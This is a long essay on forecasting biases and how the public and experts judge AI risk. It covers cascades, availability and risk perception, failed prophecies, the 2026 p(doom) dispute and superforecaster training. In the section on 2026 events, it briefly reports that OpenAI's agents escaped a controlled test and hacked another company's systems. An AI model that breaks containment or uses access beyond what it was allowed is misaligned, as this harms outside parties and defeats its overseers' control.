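Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this with students in 1997, using evidence of the same strength, and cascades formed in more than 70% of the rounds in which they were possible. But people copy others less than the theory implies. Georg Weizsäcker analysed 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that people gave their own evidence too much weight. When following others was the better choice, they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

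Sharing estimates can also undermine a group's average. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and three colleagues paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the yearly number of murders in Switzerland. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, some received no information, while others saw either the average or all of the answers from their group of 12. Those who saw other answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. Simon Farrell replied that individual students' estimates did improve, which is what matters to someone who has to rely on one person. Teams of forecasters can also benefit from sharing their reasons along with their estimates.

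In groupthink, members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to keep the peace, whereas people in a cascade say what they believe and may never have met. The psychologist Irving Janis wrote about groupthink in 1972, and one of his examples was President Kennedy's advisers, some of whom kept quiet about their objections before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Collecting answers separately before any discussion prevents a cascade, but it prevents groupthink only if people also feel free to disagree afterwards. The evidence for groupthink is weaker than the evidence for cascades, because Janis worked backwards from famous failures and laboratory tests have given mixed results.

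### Are AI forecasters herding?

The medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI, as the AI Futures Project lists them, have moved much closer together:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |

Most of the change was in Lifland's forecasts. He revised his forecast in 2022 because he had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on two tests, which is a good reason. But he thinks he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. That could be herding, or those people could have given him good arguments.

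In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's benefit to programmers was growing. The survey data he used suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, but he chose five, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher. He also felt more confident because three methods of predicting when AI would automate programming gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since he chose the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project also admits that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

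Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole field, that agreement between independent methods is a stronger signal than any one method. They point to expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. But the people making these forecasts can read one another's forecasts, and they see the same news. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date in one large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period, so we would expect forecasts to move together even if the forecasters had not influenced one another.

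To tell the difference, forecasters could record their estimates privately after a new AI system comes out, and again after they see what others said. Any change in their first estimates would reflect the news, and any further change would reflect other people's influence, some of which might be justified.

A survey from early 2025 suggests that experts may not know what their colleagues think. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people for the chance that computers capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and for their guess at the median answer in their own field. The 18 experts on AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their median was 50%. The seven professional forecasters guessed too high, giving 30% when their median was 15%.

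The question was about conscious machines rather than AGI, and the groups were small. But if the AI experts had just been copying what they took to be the consensus, their answers should have been near 32%. Caviola and Saad suggest that experts who expect conscious machines soon may feel professional pressure not to say so, which would be closer to groupthink than to a cascade. They also suggest a more ordinary explanation, that people who expect such machines soon were more likely to take the survey and didn't allow for this when they guessed.

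## Estimated causes of death and the public's view of AI risk

Nobody can yet check the public's estimates of the danger from AI, but official statistics show how many people die of more familiar causes. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) compared such statistics with people's guesses and reported that people overestimate dramatic deaths, such as those from tornadoes, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as those from diabetes. Many writers have since blamed the news for these errors, and later studies confirm that the news exaggerates dramatic deaths, but they do not confirm that people's estimates follow the coverage.

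### Tornadoes and asthma

In the first experiment, 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the League of Women Voters compared pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they chose the cause they thought killed more Americans and estimated how many times more. They were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some of their mistakes were very large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet 80% of the students chose accidents, and on average they thought accidents killed 25 times as many.

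In another experiment, the researchers told 40 students that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the number for 40 other causes. These are some of their average answers (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few wild guesses):

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
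| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students overestimated deaths from the rarest causes and underestimated deaths from the common ones. How dramatic a cause was also seemed to affect their estimates. They underestimated deaths from homicide by a factor of about two, but underestimated deaths from diabetes, which killed twice as many people, by a factor of 18. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained these errors to another group and asked its members to correct for them, but the group's answers were no better than those of people who had heard no explanation.

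The researchers also counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper over 184 days. It reported 278 homicides, 29 suicides and no deaths from diabetes, although suicide was more common than homicide. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a later comparison by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic of two newspapers on opposite coasts. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease. People's estimates of deaths from each cause correlated closely with the number of deaths reported in the papers (0.85 and 0.89), even after allowing for how common each cause was. Slovic and colleagues warned that this doesn't prove the papers misled anyone, because editors may print what their readers already care about.

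### What comes to mind

In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman suggested a reason for such errors, the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. They remembered more of the famous names, and 80 of the 99 people who compared the numbers of men and women wrongly thought the list had more names of the sex with the famous names.

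Availability can mean the number of examples people remember or how easy it feels to remember them. Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues separated the two in 1991 by asking people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, apparently because the last few were hard to think of.

People's estimates also depend on where they look for examples. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, proposed that people count deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances rather than in the news. Suppose a woman knows 500 people whose risks of death match the American averages of the 1970s. Over ten years, about 18 of them will die of heart disease. There is a 37% chance that at least one will be murdered, and about a 1 in 450 chance that a tornado will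 kill one. She can therefore get a fair idea from her own circle of which common causes kill the most people, but she can learn almost nothing from it about rare ones.

In the German studies by Hertwig and colleagues, the deaths people could recall from their own circles correlated more strongly with the true numbers than newspaper mentions did (0.87 versus 0.43 for the causes in the original study). Recalled deaths also better predicted which of two causes people would call more common. Another theory predicted these choices about equally well. It assumes that people keep a roughly accurate mental record of how often things happen, but that unreliable memory pulls their estimates towards the average.

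Random error could also explain much of the tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. A real bias would not depend on how researchers group the answers, but when Hertwig and colleagues grouped them by people's estimates instead of by the true numbers, the pattern reversed. The causes people thought were rare were more common than they had guessed, and those they thought were common were rarer.

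In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the original data along with later studies from Germany and Switzerland, comparing how people and the media ranked the causes of death. Relative to the true order, the media placed dramatic causes about 26 percentage points higher in the ranking than undramatic ones. The difference in people's estimates was only 3 points and could plausibly have been zero. Only the 1978 data clearly showed people overestimating dramatic causes.

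This is good evidence against the usual explanation, but rankings can hide large errors, because someone who thinks tornadoes kill 700 people a year instead of 90 may still rank them correctly. Pachur also accepts that the news may affect how much people worry about a danger even if it doesn't affect how many deaths they think it causes.

The finding also may not apply to AI. People who distrust the news about murder can think about how people they know have died. Nobody knows anyone who has died in an AI catastrophe, so people must rely on news, arguments and fiction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up the film *Terminator* when he discussed AI with a reporter and said "People relate to that," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

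### After the flood

Recent events come to mind easily, and people often react to them strongly for a while. Slovic and colleagues report that sales of earthquake insurance rose sharply after an earthquake and then fell as memories faded. They also cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about. A recent event can therefore make people overestimate the chance of another one like it while underestimating the chance of something worse.

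In 2014, the economist Justin Gallagher found a similar pattern in American flood insurance. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood and then gradually returned to its earlier level. It also rose, by about a third as much, in places that had not flooded but received the same television stations. Gallagher thought people were learning sensibly from each flood but forgetting the earlier ones.

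This suggests that people will underestimate a danger that has never happened, perhaps partly because of normalcy bias, and may overestimate it after the first striking example. Vividness itself may matter less than many people think. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little evidence that vivid information affected people's judgments more than the same information presented less vividly. A shocking event may affect people's judgments mainly because the news covers it so much.

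Discussing a danger can also make it easier to imagine, even if it has never happened. In the 1970s, biologists publicly warned that newly created organisms might escape from laboratories. Slovic and colleagues write that leaders in the field soon regretted the warnings, because the most frightening speculations got the most publicity and people forgot that the danger was hypothetical.

In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called this kind of self-reinforcing alarm an "availability cascade". One person's warning makes a danger easier to think of, so other people find it more plausible and repeat the warning, which makes the danger even easier to think of. Some people repeat it because they assume others know something, as in an information cascade. Others have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. Campaigners and companies can start a cascade deliberately.

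One of their examples was Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989, the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that it could give children cancer. Apple sales fell, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food within months. Kuran and Sunstein considered this an overreaction, but the US Environmental Protection Agency classed Alar as a probable cause of cancer, and people still argue about how dangerous it was.

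Warnings about real dangers also spread through cascades, so an alarm that spread this way isn't necessarily false. Cascades can produce complacency too, if worried people see that nobody else is talking about a danger and decide not to mention it.

### Did the events of 2026 change people's minds about AI?

There were also striking events involving AI in 2026. That summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, and a researcher at Anthropic resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

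But many Americans were worried before any of this. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, described in Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*, 71% feared that AI would put large numbers of people permanently out of work, and 47% said AI was bad for humanity. That October, Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported that nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. These answers don't fit the idea that people ignore a danger until it has a striking example, though years of films and news stories may have provided the examples.

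Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's effect on society several times since March 2026. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of respondents called the effect negative, up from 36% in August and the highest figure so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. About 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

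The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of nearly four points, so the three-point difference is weak evidence that the warnings changed anyone's mind. The comparison also can't measure the full effect of the hacking, because some people may already have heard about it by the August poll.

Even a large change would not show that people were biased. Suppose a woman thought there was a 30% chance that AI companies couldn't reliably contain their agents. She would put the chance of a break-in like OpenAI's in a given year at 50% if they can't and 5% if they can. When she hears of one, her odds that they can't should rise from 3:7 to 30:7, a probability of 81%. Someone who became alarmed just because the story was on every channel might give a pollster the same answer.

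Further polls during a quiet period might help tell these people apart. If concern faded even though companies had become no better at containing their agents, that would look more like forgetting, as with flood insurance.

*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports an October poll in which 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for job losses and 33% for human extinction. This ranking is what we would expect if people were thinking of the summer's events, but hacking is also more likely than extinction. Seeing "a high risk of human extinction" also doesn't require thinking it probable, since someone who puts the chance at 2% may reasonably think that is far too high.

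These polls are even weaker evidence on whether people's views of AI's progress depend on the latest demonstration or blunder. The availability heuristic implies that they would. People may expect too much of AI after seeing it solve a hard mathematics problem, or too little if they remember Google's AI search summaries recommending glue on pizza in 2024. To test this, a pollster would have to ask the same people, before and after such an event, what they think AI can do. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing "too fast", but that figure measures whether they approve of the pace, not how fast they think it is.

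### Numbers and politics

People may also judge a danger by what their political allies think of it. Identity-protective cognition is a kind of motivated reasoning in which people interpret evidence so that they can keep agreeing with a group they belong to. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends over it. Even someone who reasons well could therefore gain more from agreeing with her friends than from being right.

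The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans. People who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided over climate change than those who knew less and were less numerate. They should have been less divided if the disagreement arose because some people don't understand the science. Greater numeracy went with slightly more worry among people who favoured equality and collective action, but with less worry among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

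A survey can't show that people used their skill with numbers to defend their side, so Kahan's group also ran an experiment with 1,111 people. Some participants saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream, in which 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream got better, as did 107 of the 128 who didn't. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream can seem to work if one just compares 223 with 107. Other participants saw the same numbers as results for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the labels for half of the participants, so that the correct answer favoured the ban in only one version.

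The most numerate people did much better than others on the skin cream question. On the gun question, they did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. They were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when it did, compared with about 25 points for the least numerate. Kahan and his colleagues called this "motivated numeracy".

Later studies have supported only part of this finding. Emil Persson and his colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested the idea on a large representative sample of Americans in 2023. Both groups found that people's politics affected how they read the numbers, but neither found good evidence that the effect was stronger among people who were better at arithmetic.

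Group loyalty may not explain the remaining effect, either. A quick look at the numbers suggests a wrong answer. Someone who already believes that answer may stop there, while someone who finds it surprising checks the percentages. People could do this because of evidence they had seen before, even if they didn't care what their friends thought.

On AI, Americans do differ by party, but they also agree on a good deal. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times, and most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. The Pulse of NH gives these figures:

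| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Party seems to matter most for inequality, which the parties argued about long before AI. The gap on extinction could come from identity-protective cognition, particularly since President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But Republicans may also trust him more or have more faith in companies, and these polls do not report whether the gap is wider among more numerate people. Identity-protective cognition could make one party too worried and the other too complacent, so finding it would not show whether the public as a whole is too worried.

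The division may also be recent, or depend on the question. A mid-September survey reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and that views of AI did not closely follow party or age. Expectations about work were a better predictor, since people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects.

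## A failed doomsday prophecy of 1954 and the 2026 quarrel over p(doom)

Critics sometimes compare people who fear an AI catastrophe to members of a doomsday cult, who supposedly believe even more firmly after the world fails to end. This view of cults comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Their notes, which an archive has since unsealed, suggest that the book misreported what happened.

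### The flood that never came

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her most important followers, lost his job at a university health centre for promoting her teachings too aggressively.

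The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers. According to their book, the members did little to attract converts before the 21st and turned away most reporters. No saucers came, and early that morning Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. The group then contacted the newspapers itself, and most members went on believing.

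Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. A man who trusts Martin's messages and sees no flood could stop trusting them, but that is painful if he has lost his job over them. He can instead find an excuse for the failure, which is easier to believe if other people accept it, so he tries to win converts. The psychologists expected believers to do this only when they were deeply committed and had the support of other believers. They suggested that the theory could also explain how Christianity spread after the crucifixion.

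### What the archives show

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' notes and 1950s UFO magazines. He concluded that the book's major claims are false and that its authors knew it.

The group had been looking for converts for months before the flood was due. In spring 1954, Martin reported that aliens had told her to spread the news. That August, Laughead sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them printed it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* did.

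The psychologists also treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The psychologists included this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, she spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant. They cited his visit as evidence that the group was now recruiting hard.

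The group fell apart soon after the 21st. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades, but none of the 24 volumes that her later followers compiled describes or defends the prophecy.

The observers also influenced the people they were studying. They made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. Martin believed Riecken was an important spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first attempt to explain why and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead's reply seemed to confirm the theory. He said that he had "given up just about everything" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside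 and announced that his own doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

Another observer invented a prophetic dream and faked messages from aliens. She and a colleague also discouraged a psychologist who was checking on the welfare of the Laugheads' children.

Kelly's evidence about the recruiting and the interference is strong, and he has put the documents online for others to check. It is less clear that the believers simply gave up. Claiming never to have expected a physical rescue is arguably another excuse for the prophecy's failure. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. Kelly answers that Festinger's theory was about belief in the specific prophecy, and that they had believed in UFOs before the prophecy was made.

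Gulyas also thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance does not depend on this case. Psychologists have tested it in many experiments, but David Vaidis and his colleagues got a mixed result in 2024 when they repeated a standard one with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the view they had defended. However, those who had been reminded that they were free to refuse moved no further than those who had not, although the theory predicts they should.

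### Other failed prophecies

Later researchers looked for a rush to recruit in other groups and mostly didn't find one. In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported that a Pentecostal group had not tried to win converts after its prophecy failed. Robert Balch and two colleagues found in 1983 that a failed prediction left a Bahá'í group smaller and less enthusiastic. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end of the world several times, found that failed predictions harmed their recruiting.

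Researchers disagree more about whether such groups survive. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed the studies and concluded that many do, though for more complicated reasons than the 1956 book gave. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that most collapse and that reviews like Dawson's suffer from survivorship bias, because surviving groups are easier to find. Suppose 80 of 100 groups collapse after their prophecies fail. A researcher who later finds all 20 survivors but only five of the collapsed groups will think that 80% survive, when only 20% do.

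Kelly checked five groups that another reviewer had listed as survivors. Two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many of its members, and he could not verify what happened to another. He also found that groups did better when they based their prophecy on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible rather than on one person's revelations.

The research therefore doesn't support the assumption that people who predict a catastrophe will believe in it more firmly if it doesn't happen. Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs hardly lowered their confidence after wrong forecasts is better evidence that people cling to failed predictions, but his hedgehogs included both optimists and pessimists.

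### Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before 2030, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

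Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that current models could not do it, but that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

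The next day, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect. In a Financial Times column, the economist Tim Harford points out that Hinton also said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Some coverage confused these claims. The Irish Times put the chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030, at more than 10%. But Hubinger's figure covered ten years, and Coxon mentioned the end of the decade without giving a probability. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before that World Cup.

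Unlike Martin's prophecy, Hubinger's forecast can't fail on a particular day. If everyone is alive in 2036, he can correctly say that he gave survival up to a 90% chance.

### Is 10% a meaningful number?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to figures like Hubinger's without accusing anyone of dishonesty. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in 2026, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar cases, as car insurers do, or calculate from a reliable theory, as with asteroid impacts. Otherwise, she has to rely on her own judgment. Human extinction by AI has no similar past cases, and there is no reliable theory for calculating its probability, so only judgment is left. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think judgment alone justifies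 burdensome government policies, such as restricting the open release of AI models.

This is a good reason not to treat either 10% or 0.1% as a measurement, but a government that does nothing is also making a judgment about the risk. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and reduce the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 10,000. An official doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%, but she has to judge whether it is above that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a similar calculation might justify defences against an alien invasion, and that the official is also guessing how much the rule would help.

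Harford asks whether exchanging p(doom) figures starts a serious conversation about AI or helps people avoid one. He describes a newer project involving Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast smaller disasters as well as enormous ones. Researchers can check forecasts of disasters that kill a thousand people, and they might learn something about the larger risks from the results. The AI systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

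### Charges against the worried

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that talk of extinction may be partly a marketing strategy for some people. Before Coxon resigned, Marcus had made the related argument in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent AGI had given AI companies free publicity, made them richer, and made governments want the technology more. Marcus himself wants much more work on AI safety and worries that people will ignore a later warning that turns out to be true. However, his complaint is about the warnings' effects, and a true warning could have had the same effects.

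Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before receiving any shares, which employees get after six months. He also said many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If so, they differ from planners who made their forecasts look better to please their bosses. But this is only Coxon's account, and he also said many people at OpenAI had not really taken in how much was at stake.

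Giving up money suggests that Coxon believes what he says, but it doesn't show that he is right. Laughead lost his job over Martin's prophecy of a flood, which didn't happen.

Prospect instead accuses the AI industry of spreading a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so clever. Coxon told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic thought they and their competitors were about to "decide the fate of humanity". It is reasonable to ask whether they believe this partly because it gives them a flattering role. But people who think their work could change the world are sometimes right, as Szilard was about the chain reaction. Prospect has a stronger case when it asks why journalists defer to people who build AI on questions that also involve politics and society.

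Others see the fear of AI as the latest example of an old habit of predicting that technology will destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists earlier examples. After the First World War, people expected ever more powerful weapons to end civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Palladium says that none has destroyed civilisation so far, but accepts that each prediction has to be judged on its own reasoning.

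This record counts heavily against anyone who said destruction was certain, but only weakly against someone who puts the chance at 10%. If each of those five dangers had independently had a 10% chance of ending civilisation, there would still have been a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none did. The record is also biased, because if one of the dangers had killed everyone, nobody would be left to make the list. Some warnings may also have made disaster less likely. Palladium mentions that fear of modern weapons led to a treaty limiting warships.

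### Charges against the unworried

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI, reviewed more than a dozen biases that could distort people's judgment of global catastrophes. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang extended his work to AI. They repeat his point that nobody can remember a human extinction, so the availability heuristic might lead people to underestimate the risk of one. Normalcy bias could have the same effect if people wait for a disaster before they take any warning seriously.

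People also tend to believe statements they have heard many times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that this could help a company that keeps saying its products are safe, but it could equally make people believe repeated headlines about extinction.

Developers may also persist with a dangerous design because they have already spent years on it. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between parts of an imaginary company. Students who had themselves chosen which part to fund gave it more money after it did badly than after it did well. People who have spent a career warning about AI may be reluctant to change their views for the same reason.

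Davies and Roy-Stang suggest experiments to test whether these biases affect AI developers, but they don't show that any of them does. They cite a count of more than 200 human biases, which is enough for a critic to find one to fit almost any opinion.

The charge of wishful thinking is especially hard to prove. Véliz says that what people want influences what they predict, but experiments have found little evidence that wanting an outcome changes the probability people give it. Her argument that technology executives may overestimate how much their money and bunkers protect them is stronger. She adds that the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. This second problem would remain even if every executive judged the risk perfectly, because someone who gets most of the profit and little of the harm has a reason to take too many risks.

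Companies have a financial reason to call their products safe, since alarm could lead to costly rules. But critics also say that AI companies profit from talk of doom. If financial interest explains alarm and reassurance equally well, we can't use it to decide which to discount.

### How much an alarm is worth

Suppose someone initially gives a danger a 5% chance of being real, and a witness then raises the alarm. How far this should change her mind depends on how often such a witness would raise it if the danger were real, and how often if it weren't. Here are three imaginary witnesses:

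| Chance of an alarm if the danger is real | Chance of an alarm if it isn't | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability of danger if the witness stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 30% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 2% | 34% | 4% |

The first witness would raise the alarm whatever the facts were, so his alarm is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 5%. The second witness often raises false alarms, but he is three times as likely to speak up when the danger is real as when it is not, so his alarm raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%. The third might be an employee who would suffer serious consequences for speaking out. She usually keeps quiet even when there is danger, so her silence is only weak evidence of safety, but her alarm raises the odds to 10:19.

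Bias therefore usually weakens testimony without making it evidence for the opposite view. An alarm would be a reason to feel safer only if the witness were more likely to raise it when there was no danger, and a real person like that is hard to imagine. The same applies to reassurance. If an executive would call AI safe 90% of the time whether or not it was, his saying so should also leave the listener's estimate at 5%.

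Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and had probably seen much of the same evidence and heard the same arguments, so the second of their alarms should raise the probability much less than an independent one would. Two independent alarms from people like the second witness in the table would raise it from 5% to 32%.

### When a charge of bias is fair

Hubinger gave no calculation for the 10% in his post, so readers have to decide how far to trust his judgment, and it is fair to ask about his biases. They might reasonably consider that someone who thought the risk was tiny would be less likely to spend a career on alignment, which makes alignment researchers a poor sample of expert opinion, even if each of them is honest. But his statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence deserves more trust, because he leads work on that problem and the admission embarrasses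 his employer.

A critic also needs evidence that the bias affected this person or group. Wachs had such evidence because transport planners admitted to him that they had adjusted their forecasts. A forecaster whose p(doom) moved every time he changed employers would also deserve suspicion, though his new colleagues might have shown him something important. Comparing people with different interests can help too, as when economists and machine-learning specialists in METR's study made almost the same mistake about AI coding tools.

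None of this helps much when someone makes an argument that others can check. Yudkowsky ended his 2008 review by advising readers to look for factual errors before discussing anyone's psychology, because the psychology hardly matters if the facts are right. In a draft from the summer of 2025, Marcus gave reasons to doubt that AGI would arrive within two or three years. One was that language models often failed to tell the time, count letters or follow the rules of chess. People can test newer models on these tasks without knowing anything about his motives.

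## Training forecasters: the Good Judgment Project

Pointing out a forecaster's biases does not improve her next forecast. The largest experiment on how to improve forecasts was a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran it from 2011 to 2015, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin. The government had created IARPA partly because its intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that the country had weapons of mass destruction.

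A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The project started with more than 2,000 volunteers, all with university degrees and most of them American men. It paid them for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, but also published a leaderboard.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions to test what improved their forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. Some volunteers had about 45 minutes of online training and others had none. Some worked alone, and others joined online teams that shared news and argued about their forecasts. After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% (60 people) into five elite teams and called them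 superforecasters.

The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used an older version of the score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), so someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
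| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and both together by 28%. Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last.

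In the first year, some people worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. They did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts and worse than teams. Seeing other people's forecasts can cause herding, but here it helped on balance. Discussion seems to have helped more, although the teams had also learned how to criticise one another constructively, which may explain part of their advantage.

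The reason for the superforecasters' accuracy is harder to identify, because the project chose them for their records instead of at random. Luck can't be the main reason, since people who top a table by luck tend to fall back the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. People who keep up with the news have an advantage because the score covers every day a question is open. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy among the volunteers generally.

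All the groups were somewhat overconfident. When people made early forecasts on a question with 100% certainty, they were right only about 70% of the time.

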